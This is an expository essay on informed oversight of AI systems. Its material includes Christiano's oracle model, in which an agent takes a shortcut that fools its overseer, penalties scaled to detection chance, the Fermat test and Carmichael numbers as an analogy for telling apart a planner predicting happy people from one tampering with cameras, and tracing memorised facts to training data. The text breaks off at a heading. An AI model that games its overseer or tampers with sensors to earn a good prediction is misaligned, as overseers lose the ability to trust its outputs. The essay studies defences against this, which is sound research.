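For the variant in which the agent should pick its string at random, Arbital mentions rewarding the agent for generating its answer in a provably random way. Something similar works in Christiano's model. Suppose the overseer sends a random 20-bit string r along with x and accepts only answers that begin with r. Honest search still takes about 65,000 queries, because the agent can set the first 20 bits to r and vary the rest. But an agent that uses the shortcut now has to try values of z until O(zxx) begins with r, which takes about a million queries,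 16 times as many as honest search.

In the model, the trick works because worthless answers are rare among those that pass and the overseer doesn't mind which good answer it gets. Arbital expresses doubt that the approach extends to very different problems. It is hard to see how it would help with essays, since making a student begin with a random sentence wouldn't stop them copying the rest.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* looks for a more general method. It adds a reward for the entropy of the agent's answers, which measures how widely the agent spreads its choices. An agent that chose evenly among all passing answers would have an entropy of 144 bits, while one that used the shortcut with a random z would have 128 bits, so in principle the extra reward favours honesty.

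But the overseer would have to measure the difference. Both agents seem to give a new random string every time, and even the one using the shortcut probably wouldn't repeat itself until it had answered about 2^64 times. Christiano replied that a second model trained to estimate each answer's probability would fail for the same reason that oversight is hard, because it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones either. The participants then discussed agents whose computations can run backwards, which would make the entropy easier to calculate, but agreed that this wouldn't work for one-way functions.

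Christiano also doubted that the ideal solution would be enough. In many real tasks a good plan must satisfy strict constraints, while a plan with one subtle flaw can vary freely in all its other steps. Bad plans may then far outnumber good ones, and a reward for variety would favour them.

### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

If the overseer can rarely catch the agent, it could punish the agent more severely when it does. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applies to informed oversight Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment should increase as it becomes less certain. The overseer needs only a method that detects forbidden actions with some probability p above zero, and it makes the penalty inversely proportional to p.

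Say that an undetected shortcut earns 1 and a detected one costs 2/p. The agent's expected reward for cheating is then

(1 − p) × 1 − p × (2/p) = −1 − p,

which is negative however small p is. If an overseer checks an essay against a few random books and has a one in a thousand chance of picking the one the agent copied, the penalty is 2,000 and the expected reward for copying is about −1.

Saunders applies the method to the oracle model by having the overseer test a random z, which takes one extra query per answer. With the sizes used here, p is 2^-128 and the penalty is 2^129, or about 7 × 10^38. Cheating still has an expected reward of −1, so an agent that understood the rule and calculated its expected reward would search honestly.

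A penalty normally affects a reinforcement learner's training only if the learner receives it. If the learner gave a billion answers a second for the present age of the universe, the overseer would have about a one in 800 billion chance of ever guessing a correct z. Every cheating answer would earn 1, and training would produce the same agent as it would with no penalty. A commenter on *Improbable Oversight* raised this objection for detection chances below one in a billion, and 2^-128 is about 3 × 10^29 times smaller than that.

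The commenter also noted that an agent needs roughly Var(R)/ε² examples to estimate the expected reward of an action to within ε, where Var(R) is the variance of the reward. Here the variance is about 4/p, or 2^130, so even a crude estimate, to within 1, takes about 2^130 examples. That is four times the number of guesses the overseer would need to try every possible z.

The reply was that an agent intelligent enough to model the reward rule doesn't need to experience the penalty. It could estimate separately how good an answer looks and whether particular advice would expose it, then calculate the expected reward. During training it could ask the overseer about particular cases. This would work in the oracle model, where the agent knows z and could ask whether it would expose the answer, but asking would give z to the overseer. The approach also requires an agent that already cares about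 the calculated reward, whereas the commenter's point was that reinforcement learners acquire such preferences only through the rewards they receive.

Another suggestion was to show the agent ready-made examples of plagiarism with the penalties attached. In the oracle model, the overseer can easily make equivalent examples by choosing its own z. The commenter objected that an agent might learn only that the methods in the examples lead to penalties, which would help little against methods nobody has thought of.

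The penalty becomes much more useful when the overseer can see a little of the agent's working. Saunders suggests sampling random locations from a record of the agent's memory. If z sits in readable form at one of a thousand locations and the overseer inspects one of them, p is one in a thousand, and the agent will incur the penalty many times during training. As the commenter noted, this brings back the question of whether the overseer can understand the agent's internals. But the requirement is weaker, because recognising z once in a thousand attempts is easier than recognising it nine times in ten.

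Large penalties can also distort the choices of agents that mean to be honest. In Saunders's example, an agent can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. It chooses the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it might reproduce one by accident.

### When the program stores the preimage openly

Preimages cause far less trouble when the program keeps them in plain view. Suppose a program claims that a published SHA-256 hash h has a preimage ending in 1, and its code contains a 256-bit string w that it uses to support the claim. The overseer copies w, hashes it once, compares the result with h and looks at the last bit. That settles whether the claim is true and why the program makes it. (Cryptographers also have ways for a program to prove that it knows w without revealing it.)

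The practical version of universality in *Towards formalizing universality* gives the overseer this kind of access. If the agent took the shortcut, a transcript of its computation contains zxx. The overseer then needs two queries, one to check that O(y) begins with x and one to confirm that O(zxx) is y. The agent used one query, so an overseer with three times the agent's budget can make both.

The access is more useful when the overseer can easily find the stored string. In a one-gigabyte program, w could start at any of about a billion positions, and an overseer that ignored the rest of the code could hash the string at each position and compare the result with h. If the programmer cut w into two pieces and scattered them, there would be about 10^18 combinations. A machine computing 10^21 hashes a second could try them all in a millisecond. Three pieces would take it about 12 days, and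 four about 32 million years. With four pieces, the overseer has to follow the program's own instructions for putting w together, so it has to understand them.

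## What can a computation know about a number whose factors nobody else can find?

Like a preimage, the factors of a large number are hard to find and easy to check. But factors can also affect what a program does when neither the program nor anyone else has them, which makes it less clear what the program knows.

### When the program holds the factors

Consider N = 8,051 = 83 × 97 again, and suppose that only C, which stores both factors, can factor a four-digit number. Everyone knows that N is the product of two primes. Let X be 1 if the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 0 otherwise. Since 83 = 4 × 20 + 3, X is 0.

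The overseer, A, can work out part of the answer. An odd number leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 on division by 4, and 8,051 leaves 3. If both its prime factors left the same remainder, their product would leave 1, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which also leaves 1. So one prime leaves 1 and the other leaves 3. A can't tell which is smaller, and the two arrangements are about equally common across many numbers of this kind, so A gives X a probability of 0.5. C looks up 83 and gives it 0.

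The outside judge can't factor N either. Before hearing from C, the judge puts X at 0.5 and expects A to do the same, so the dominance equation holds. Then the judge learns that A's estimate of X is about 0.5, and that C's value for the smaller prime divides N and leaves a remainder of 3. If Φ stands for this information and 𝔼¹ for A's beliefs, the two sides of the equation are now

𝔼[X | Φ] = 0 and 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ] ≈ 0.5.

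The judge sides with C, so A doesn't dominate it.

A's estimate of 0.5 isn't a mistake, because if A gave 0.5 for thousands of such numbers, X would be 1 for about half of them. The failure doesn't depend on a strange choice of Φ either. This Φ takes one line to state and needs C's value only to the nearest whole number, so it seems to meet Christiano's conditions for a "nice" property.

With a 2,048-bit N, only the resources needed change. C stores two primes of 1,024 bits each. The last two binary digits of a number give its remainder on division by 4, so C can find X by reading two bits. No published method beats 0.5 on X with much less computation than factoring N, which would take far more computation than A has available. The judge's check is still a single division.

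An overseer who can read C's memory could copy the factors, as with a preimage stored in plain view. But C can have the factors without storing either of them. Suppose it stores only 7,872, which is how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 8,051 share no factor with 8,051. For a product of two primes p and q, that count is always (p − 1)(q − 1), which equals N − (p + q) + 1. So

p + q = 8,051 − 7,872 + 1 = 180.

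Two numbers that add up to 180 and multiply to 8,051 must be 90 ± √(90² − 8,051), which is 90 ± 7, or 83 and 97. *Primality proving* (2023), a set of MIT lecture notes by Andrew Sutherland, points out that computing the count for a product of two primes is therefore as hard as factoring it. An overseer who checked whether any number in C's memory divides N would find no factor, although C has all it needs to work out X.

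### A test that detects factors without finding them

Anyone who checks C's factors at full size will also want to know that both are prime. Trying possible divisors of a 1,024-bit number would take far too long, so they use a test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors.

The simplest such test comes from a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If N is prime, then a^N leaves the remainder a when divided by N, for every whole number a below N. The Fermat test picks a at random and checks whether this holds. Repeated squaring makes the check fast. For a 2,048-bit N, it takes about 2,000 squarings and at most as many other multiplications, and keeping only the remainder at each step stops the numbers from growing.

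For N = 8,051 and a = 2, dividing a^N by N leaves a remainder of 4,548. The remainder would be 2 if 8,051 were prime, so 8,051 is composite. This is a complete proof, and it doesn't use the factors 83 and 97.

The factors still determine the result. The remainders of the powers of a repeat every 82 steps on division by 83 and every 96 steps on division by 97 (or sooner, for some values of a). N passes for every a only if both cycles fit a whole number of times into N − 1 = 8,050 steps, and neither 82 nor 96 divides 8,050. A full trace of the test would show about a dozen squarings of numbers below 8,051, but neither factor.

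Saying that the test knows the factor 83 would be a stretch, because getting from 4,548 to 83 means factoring 8,051, and Christiano's definition excludes readings in which the interpreter does the hard work. We can reasonably ascribe to the test only the belief that 8,051 is composite, and A can reach the same belief by running the same test.

### How 561 passes

Some composite numbers pass the Fermat test for some choices of a. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168. Trying a second value of a rules out most of these composites, but 561 passes for every a.

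The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three of these divide 560. Take the factor 11. If a isn't a multiple of 11, then a^10 leaves 1 on division by 11. Since 561 = 56 × 10 + 1,

a^561 = (a^10)^56 × a,

which leaves the same remainder as a. If a is a multiple of 11, both remainders are 0. The same argument works for 3, where the cycle fits 280 times into 560, and for 17, where it fits 35 times. So a^561 − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561, whatever a is.

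Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. Korselt's criterion, from 1899, identifies them exactly. A composite number N is a Carmichael number if and only if

- N is squarefree, meaning that no prime divides it twice, and
- for every prime p that divides N, p − 1 divides N − 1.

Both conditions are necessary. The only prime factor of 9 is 3, and 3 − 1 = 2 divides 9 − 1 = 8, so 9 satisfies the second condition. But 9 isn't squarefree, and it fails the test with a = 2, because 2^9 = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9.

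No product of two different primes can be a Carmichael number, so the N in an RSA key never is. Stanford's *Carmichael Numbers* proves this using the identity N − 1 = q(p − 1) + (q − 1), where N = pq and p is the larger prime. For N to be a Carmichael number, p − 1 would have to divide N − 1, and therefore also q − 1, which is smaller. Carmichael numbers are also rare. MIT gives the first four as 561, 1,105, 1,729 and 2,821, and counts 20,138,200 below 10^21. There are about 2 × 10^19 primes in that range, or roughly a trillion for every Carmichael number. In 1994 Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, so no finite list of exceptions can repair the test.

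### Two reasons for the same result

In December 2022 Christiano used Carmichael numbers to ask whether an overseer can always tell why a computation gave a particular output. He was then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts from an AI system that chooses plans by predicting what cameras will show afterwards. The system usually predicts smiling faces because the plan leaves people happy, but it would also predict them if the plan involved tampering with the cameras.

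Christiano calls these two different mechanisms. A mechanism, here, is the explanation of why a computation gives a particular output on a particular input. ARC hoped that an overseer could examine the system's internal workings, see which mechanism was responsible for a prediction, and reject plans whose good predictions came from tampering. The Fermat test shows how this might fail:

| Fermat test | Cameras |
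|---|---|
| N passes | The system predicts smiling faces |
| N is prime | People are happy |
| N is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
| A search for a number that passes and has some further property | A search for a workable plan with a good prediction |

Searching for a number with a special property can make a rare exception common. Suppose someone wants a prime below 10^21 with a property found in only one prime in 10^15 but in one Carmichael number in 100. About 21,000 primes and 201,000 Carmichael numbers in that range have it. Anyone who used the Fermat test to look for such a prime would get a composite Carmichael number about nine times in ten.

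Primes and Carmichael numbers seem to pass the Fermat test for different reasons. A prime N has only one prime factor p, which is N itself, so p − 1 equals N − 1. A Carmichael number has several prime factors, and p − 1 happens to divide N − 1 for each of them. But this could be a single mechanism, since both kinds of number are squarefree and meet the same divisibility condition. Christiano lists this objection among the things he was trying to settle. (His post gives only the divisibility condition and omits squarefreeness, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

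Christiano treated them as different because of how often the test passes. Near 10^21, about one number in 48 is prime, and about one in 48 passes. He knew of no way to explain the pass rate without first working out how common primes are. So when a random number passes, it seems reasonable to say that it usually passes *because* it is prime.

Training might produce a network that runs the Fermat test, because the test is simple and nearly always right about whether a number is prime. Overseers could then have no way to tell whether a number passed because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number. The tests that exclude Carmichael numbers are more complicated, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. People had Fermat's theorem for more than three centuries before anyone found these stronger tests in the 1970s.

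### Tests that tell the reasons apart

The Miller–Rabin test changes very little. If N is prime, the only numbers below N whose squares leave 1 on division by N are 1 and N − 1. The Fermat test with a = 2 amounts to checking that 2^560 leaves 1 on division by 561. Since 560 = 35 × 2^4, the Miller–Rabin test first calculates the remainder of 2^35 and then squares it repeatedly:

263 → 166 → 67 → 1.

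The square of 67 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime. The Fermat test misses this because it checks only the final remainder, which is 1.

The Miller–Rabin test detects any odd composite number with probability at least 3/4 for each randomly chosen base a. The chance that 100 independent choices of a all fail to detect it is at most 4^-100, or about 6 × 10^-61. The test is very fast, and according to MIT it is the most widely used primality test.

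The AKS test, named after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, uses algebra with an unknown X. If N is prime, then

(X + a)^N = X^N + a

once each coefficient has been replaced by its remainder on division by N. For N = 3 and a = 1, the full expansion is X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, and the two middle terms disappear because 3 divides their coefficients. For N = 4, the middle coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 doesn't divide 6. A large N has far too many coefficients to check, so the test treats X^r as 1 for some small r, which leaves only r of them. Christiano describes a randomised version that is very likely to expose any composite N. The original version involves no randomness and was the first fast test of that kind with a proof that it always works, though it is too slow for everyday use.

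With either test, an overseer can find out why a number passed the Fermat test. For Carmichael numbers, Miller–Rabin can also provide factors. Since 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561. Neither 66 nor 68 is a multiple of 561, so each must share a factor with it. Euclid's algorithm finds these shared factors, 33 and 17, almost instantly. The same method works on every Carmichael number, because the squaring ends at 1 for any a that shares no factor with the number.

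The method doesn't work on 8,051, where dividing 2^8,050 by 8,051 leaves a remainder of 2,274 instead of 1. Miller–Rabin shows that 8,051 is composite but doesn't help find its factors, 83 and 97. The factors of a number like this stay hidden when it fails the Fermat test. But a composite number that passes the test for every base coprime to it is easy to factor, so Carmichael numbers are a weaker example of a hidden reason than they first appear.

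### Is there always a way to tell?

A true counterexample would need two clearly different mechanisms for the same output and no known efficient way to tell which one applies to a given input. Christiano had no such example. ARC's preferred plan therefore relied on the conjecture that sufficiently distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable.

He put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of this was both true and strong enough to rule out undetected camera tampering. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and neural networks alike, and he thought the odds were against any claim that sweeping. The lack of counterexamples was only weak evidence, because it is hard to look for exceptions to a statement that nobody has made precise. There was also a danger that people would adjust the meaning of "distinct" to exclude awkward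 cases. Still, he considered 20% high enough to make the question a priority. (ARC later also studied whether surprising behaviour must have an explanation at all.)

The Fermat test suggests that a hidden structure can affect a computation's output without showing up anywhere inside it. Christiano's other example uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. A perfect matching in the table is a choice of non-zero entries with exactly one in each row and one in each column, and the determinant adds or subtracts the product of the entries in each perfect matching. In a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is ad − bc.

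If the determinant isn't zero, the table must contain a perfect matching, though the calculation doesn't identify one. A table with 1,000 rows has more than 10^2,567 possible arrangements, but calculating its determinant takes about a billion steps.

A determinant can be zero because the table has no perfect matching, as with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0). It can also be zero because the table has perfect matchings whose products cancel, as with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), where 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0. In an earlier comment, Christiano explained how to tell these cases apart by replacing the non-zero entries with new random numbers. The second table might become (5, 3) and (4, 7), with a determinant of 23, while the first will give zero every time. With large random entries, an accidental cancellation is very unlikely to recur, so computing one more determinant distinguishes the two mechanisms here too.

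### A discriminator that exists and one that can be found

A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that "distinguishable" can mean two things. It could mean that a discriminator exists, which is an efficient program that takes an input and identifies which mechanism produced the output. Or it could mean that someone can efficiently construct a discriminator from the model alone. Miller–Rabin is a discriminator for the Fermat test, but nobody has a general method for turning the Fermat test into Miller–Rabin. An overseer with a newly trained network would need such a method to find a discriminator, even if they knew that one existed.

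Christiano replied that no method could do this for every program, because of obfuscation. Suppose a program outputs 1 if either of two conditions, A or B, is true. An overseer can check A and B separately if the code is readable. If someone has obfuscated the code, a discriminator that undoes the obfuscation and checks the conditions still exists, but finding it from the code may be infeasible.

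He thought this case was manageable. The obfuscated program has to contain the secret key used to scramble it, so it takes more information to specify than the discriminator does. If training can find the program, it should also be able to find the discriminator. He therefore proposed a weaker requirement, in which the method also receives advice that is no harder to learn than the model.

For the Fermat test, the advice would have to be shorter than the test and its explanation but still enough to produce a correct primality test. It might specify which parts of the calculation to randomise. Christiano thought AKS was the most promising target. It closely resembles the Fermat test, because setting X to 0 in the AKS identity leaves exactly Fermat's condition, a^N = a. But to find AKS this way, a general method would have to rediscover a deep fact about primes without using any number theory,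 which he called a tall order. Even if it did, training might find the Fermat test much more easily than AKS.

An overseer may fail to find a discriminator that exists, which is a different problem from there being none to find. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers what would happen if no efficient discriminator could be learned for camera tampering. Training then couldn't produce a system that correctly reported whether people were safe, even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations. Interpretability tools would have the same limit, since an overseer might understand the predictor in some sense and still be unable to tell whether a plan looked good because of tampering.

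### Missing capability or hidden knowledge?

The main objection in the comments was that the Fermat test shows a lack of capability rather than hidden knowledge. A system trained on numbers that include no Carmichael numbers has no way to learn about them. The commenter compared this to someone tampering with cameras through an unknown kind of physics. The tampering would fool the system and everyone else, and the remedy would be better training data. The system also couldn't deliberately use a method of tampering that it didn't know about.

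Christiano replied that the system doesn't need to know about tampering to choose it. A program can generate numbers at random, run the Fermat test on each, and output the first one that passes and has the required property, which may well be a Carmichael number. In the same way, a system can go through plans until it finds one it predicts will look good. He was worried about cases in which the ordinary rules the system learned in training also predict that tampering will succeed. Tampering that relies on unknown physics didn't worry him, because a system that can't predict the effects of such tampering has no reason to favour it.

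The search needs only a prediction, not a concept of tampering, so this seems right, though incomplete. Christiano accepted that such a system "doesn't know", in some sense, whether the people are really there, and that we might not want to call this an alignment failure. But he didn't want to rely on that distinction while "knowledge" remained so vague, because the plans could be just as harmful.

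The commenter also doubted that a predictor of the physical world could resemble the Fermat test. To predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, a system would presumably have to represent the tampering, and an overseer could then look for that representation. Christiano agreed that a system that didn't represent the tampering would be bizarre. His post suggests that primes may be unusual because being prime is more like a raw fact than something with interesting parts. He also conceded in the comments that he had only one example, which he called "lame", and that it felt very unlike tampering with a camera.

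Another reader asked whether a request is coherent if the person making it can't tell the good outcome from the bad one. For primes it is, because the definition of a prime doesn't mention any test. Someone in 1640 could ask for a large prime and mean something exact without being able to recognise one. It is less obvious that "the people are safe" has a meaning as independent of every way of checking it.

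## What reason is there to find when a model has simply memorised a fact?

An overseer who finds a preimage or a pair of prime factors in a program's memory can check it with a quick calculation. Most facts that a language model stores cannot be checked this way. If a model's weights contain the date a bridge opened, no calculation on that date will show whether it is correct.

### A date from a lost letter

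Suppose one letter in a model's training data records that a village bridge opened on 14 May 1887. The letter has since burned, the developer has deleted the training data, and no other copy exists. When a user asks about the bridge, the model still gives the date.

An overseer who knows only that the bridge opened in the nineteenth century would give each possible date a probability of about 1 in 36,500. The weights could store any of those dates equally well. If the letter's writer had put 15 May by mistake, the model would now answer 15 May, and its computation would look no different. An overseer could detect an error in a stored preimage, however, because changing a single bit would make the hash check fail.

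An overseer may want to know four things, and the weights show one of them, the rule, at least in outline. The model recognises the bridge's name and looks up a date. The overseer can confirm this by rewording the question or naming a different bridge. Knowing the date also helps the overseer work out what else the model could do with it, such as answer someone's security question.

The weights can't show whether the date is true. The overseer can check it against other facts the model has stored, such as a flood that destroyed the bridge in 1885, but a date that is wrong by one day will probably conflict with nothing. The weights also don't show whether the date came from a letter, a novel or an engineer who planted it, because training adjusts them slightly for each batch of text and keeps only the running total.

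Even so, the overseer, A, can dominate the model, C, on this question. If A can extract the date from C, it can give the same answer with as much confidence as C's track record on similar facts warrants. C would have no evidence that A lacks, and neither could explain why the date is right, so the judge would have no reason to prefer C.

### Does every fact a computation reveals have a short proof?

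In 2016 Christiano claimed that every logical fact revealed by a computation has a short proof. The computation's trace is the obvious candidate for that proof. For example, anyone who knows Fermat's little theorem can use the trace of a Fermat test on 8,051 to confirm that the number is composite, and checking the trace takes about as much work as running the test.

The date of the bridge can't be derived from axioms, so it isn't a logical fact and the claim doesn't cover it. But a program can also store a logical fact, such as the count of Carmichael numbers below 10^21, and print it on request. Its trace would show that it read a number from an address and printed it, which proves only what was stored there. A proof of the count would need a list of the numbers and an argument that none are missing, and there is no obvious way to give that argument without repeating most of the search.

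One could defend the claim by denying that the program reveals the count, since a judge who knew nothing about the program's history would have little reason to believe the number it printed. One could also treat the original search as part of the computation, so that the full trace is a proof. But "short" would then mean no longer than the original work, which may be far more than the overseer can check.

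Widening the computation to include training helps less in the bridge example. A complete trace of the training run, including the letter and every weight update, would prove that the letter gave 14 May as the date, but the letter's writer could have been wrong.

### What a recalled fact looks like inside a network

The rule "look up the date" doesn't explain how a network looks it up. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could name. By disabling parts of the network, they narrowed the lookup down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given the two parts of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the sport, but the researchers couldn't fully explain how.

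In a later post in the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that a memorised fact may have no explanation of the kind they wanted. Researchers usually explain a network by finding meaningful intermediate steps, such as a neuron that detects vertical edges in images. An edge detector is useful because many images have edges. If a task is pure memorisation, nothing the examples share helps with the answer, so the intermediate steps have nothing general to represent.

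Suppose a network decides which sport an athlete plays by adding the outputs of two neurons, where a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball. The first neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the second outputs −1 for James and −2 for Judge. The totals are 2 and −1, so both answers are right, but neither neuron represents anything beyond the number it outputs for each name. On this argument, the only complete account of the network is the full table of names and sports.

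The argument is weaker for tasks that mix memorisation with rules of thumb. Most English plurals add an "s", so a model has to memorise only exceptions such as "children". The athletes were also a mixed case, since a surname alone gives some clue to the sport. The team left open the possibility that the lookup has some meaningful organisation even if its steps don't. For example, each neuron might be a weak predictor whose errors cancel out in the total.

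*Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. Here too, the memorised information was spread through the network. It was distributed across several parts of the input and several intermediate results, rather than stored as a simple table from question to answer, and it overlapped with the machinery for solving the problems properly. The models still computed the right answers internally after they had learned to give the wrong ones.

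This could help an overseer, because a correct answer inside the network is evidence against the memorised one. But it only works if the network can work out the answer itself, and there is no way to work out when a bridge opened.

Finding where a network stores a fact is also difficult. One method, causal tracing, involves disrupting a model's internal signals and finding which ones bring back the right answer when restored. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments that changed a fact by editing weights in a different place from where causal tracing had located it.

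Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, avoided the problem by constructing network layers that store chosen facts without any training. They describe the mechanisms in trained models as still unclear. Even a complete understanding of the mechanism would answer only the first of the overseer's questions, because a layer can be built to store a false date as easily as a true one.

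### How much can a model memorise?

An overseer might hope that memorised facts are few enough to list. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit. They count a model as having memorised a text to the extent that the model helps to compress it. To exclude what any good model of the language could predict, they compare it with a reference model:

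memorised bits = log₂(probability from the model ÷ probability from the reference model),

or zero if the reference model does better.

If a reference model assigns the date 14 May 1887 a probability of 1 in 36,500 and the trained model assigns it 90%, the trained model has memorised about 15 bits. A model that assigned 90% to a false date would score the same, so the measure detects memorisation, not whether the date is correct.

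To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads). Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a sequence contained 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

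Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement using random labels and a different family of models, and got 0.78. Capacity therefore seems to depend on what the model has to store and on its training.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, almost 2,000 times as much, so most of the text can't be in the weights word for word. If the model stored nothing else, it would still have room for nearly two billion 15-bit dates, far too many for an overseer to check one at a time.

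A model may well not have memorised a date that appeared only once in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that models have more trouble recalling facts that are rarer in their training data. Even for Wikipedia, which is part of many training sets, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the entities tested. So when a model gives a date for an obscure bridge, the overseer also has to consider that the model may be guessing.

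### Tracing an answer back to the training text

If the training data still exist, the overseer can search them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models with public training data. The tool looks for passages that share exact strings of words with the model's answer. An alphabetical index of the whole text makes this fast, because each comparison can rule out half of the remaining entries, so a lookup in 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 comparisons. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the tool took about 4.5 seconds to search 3.2 billion documents.

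A match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The tool can also miss the true source if the wording differs. If the letter was dated Monday 16 May 1887 and said that the bridge had opened "on Saturday", it wouldn't contain the words "14 May 1887".

Renaming the variables in a piece of code can prevent a text search from finding its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that, on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

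In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested methods that don't need exact matches. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models on them and asked questions about their contents. They also wrote decoys on the same topics with the relevant facts removed or altered. The best of eleven standard search methods placed a correct source among its first ten results 37.3% of the time, and a ranker trained for the task raised this to 52.2%. The collection was tiny compared with a real training set, and the experimenters knew the source was in it.

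Even a passage that states the fact may not be why the model gives the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that state a fact from passages that influence the model's answer, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. Its method, TrackStar, calculates how training on each passage would change the model's parameters, then picks out the passages whose changes would make a given answer more likely.

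They compared TrackStar with a keyword search on 5,415 facts:

| | Keyword search | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| A passage stating the fact is in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. The extra training step measures influence imperfectly, because it shows a passage's effect on the finished model, not its effect during training. Retraining the model without each passage would be a better test, but it would take far too much compute.

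The influential passages are sometimes evidence that a correct answer was a guess. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, but the passage that TrackStar ranked first was about a different man, a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be falling back on associations between names and nationalities. An overseer can't tell from the answer alone whether the bridge's date came from the letter or from a similar guess.

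*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of data attribution methods. These methods cannot yet provide explanations reliably, and *NanoKnow* describes it as an open research question where in its training data a model learned a fact.

### Why the overseer gets to read the training data

Christiano's practical versions of universality allow for this problem. *Towards formalizing universality* lets the debaters refer to individual examples from the dataset, and in one version of HCH the overseer can consult individual entries. A may be able to learn the date from the weights alone, but needs the letter to judge whether the date is reliable. The letter might show that its writer attended the opening, or was repeating a rumour forty years later.

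Access to the data is less useful if A doesn't have enough compute to search them. Suppose A gets three times as much compute as C. If C is only the finished model answering one question, that isn't enough to read trillions of tokens. But Christiano was mainly interested in a C that includes the training process, and three times the compute used in training would be enough to read every document and build an index.

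An index of influence is much larger than an index of words. Chang and colleagues' index took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At the same rate, OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes. The overseer might then have to search by wording first and measure influence only for the passages it finds, and would miss influential passages that are worded differently.

If the data are gone, the overseer might try to test whether a particular document was ever in the training set. A common test checks how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to do better on texts they were trained on. Morris and colleagues scored this test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.96 after training on 19 million short texts but only 0.55 after 171 million. They predict a score of 0.5 for the average text in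 modern models, which train on far more data relative to their size. The test also requires a copy of the document, so it can't be used for the burned letter.

A developer could prepare for such losses by keeping a hash of every document. At 256 bits each, hashes of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 100 gigabytes. If someone later found an exact copy of the letter, an overseer could use the hash to confirm that the model had trained on the same text. Without a copy, the hash would not help recover the letter's contents.

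### When only the judge has read the letter

Now suppose the judge read the letter before it burned, and neither A nor C has ever seen it. The judge is sure of 14 May, while A gives that date one chance in 36,500. A therefore fails the dominance condition, even though C knows nothing about the bridge that A doesn't. The same thing happened with the random number that only the judge knew.

A does meet the commenter's weaker condition, because the judge already knows the date and nothing about A's or C's beliefs would change the judge's mind.

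But A fails even the weaker condition if the private fact changes how the judge interprets A's other beliefs, as in Christiano's counterexample, X = Z[Y]. Suppose two parish registers give different years for the opening. A has read both, while the judge has read neither but knows which one is reliable. The judge's estimate would change on learning what A believes the reliable register says.

The judge could fix this failure by telling A which register to trust. To prevent such failures in general, the judge would have to share every private fact that might combine with something A knows, without knowing in advance which facts those are.

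## What can be understood about a result that came from an enormous search?

Some facts that a program stores are ones that someone found only by searching through a vast number of possibilities. An overseer's chances of understanding such a fact depend largely on what the search left behind, which may be:

- a short certificate, such as the solution to a puzzle, which anyone can check quickly
- a long record of the search, which a computer can check but nobody could read
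- only a verdict, such as "White wins from here", or a setting that works well for no known reason.

### Short certificates

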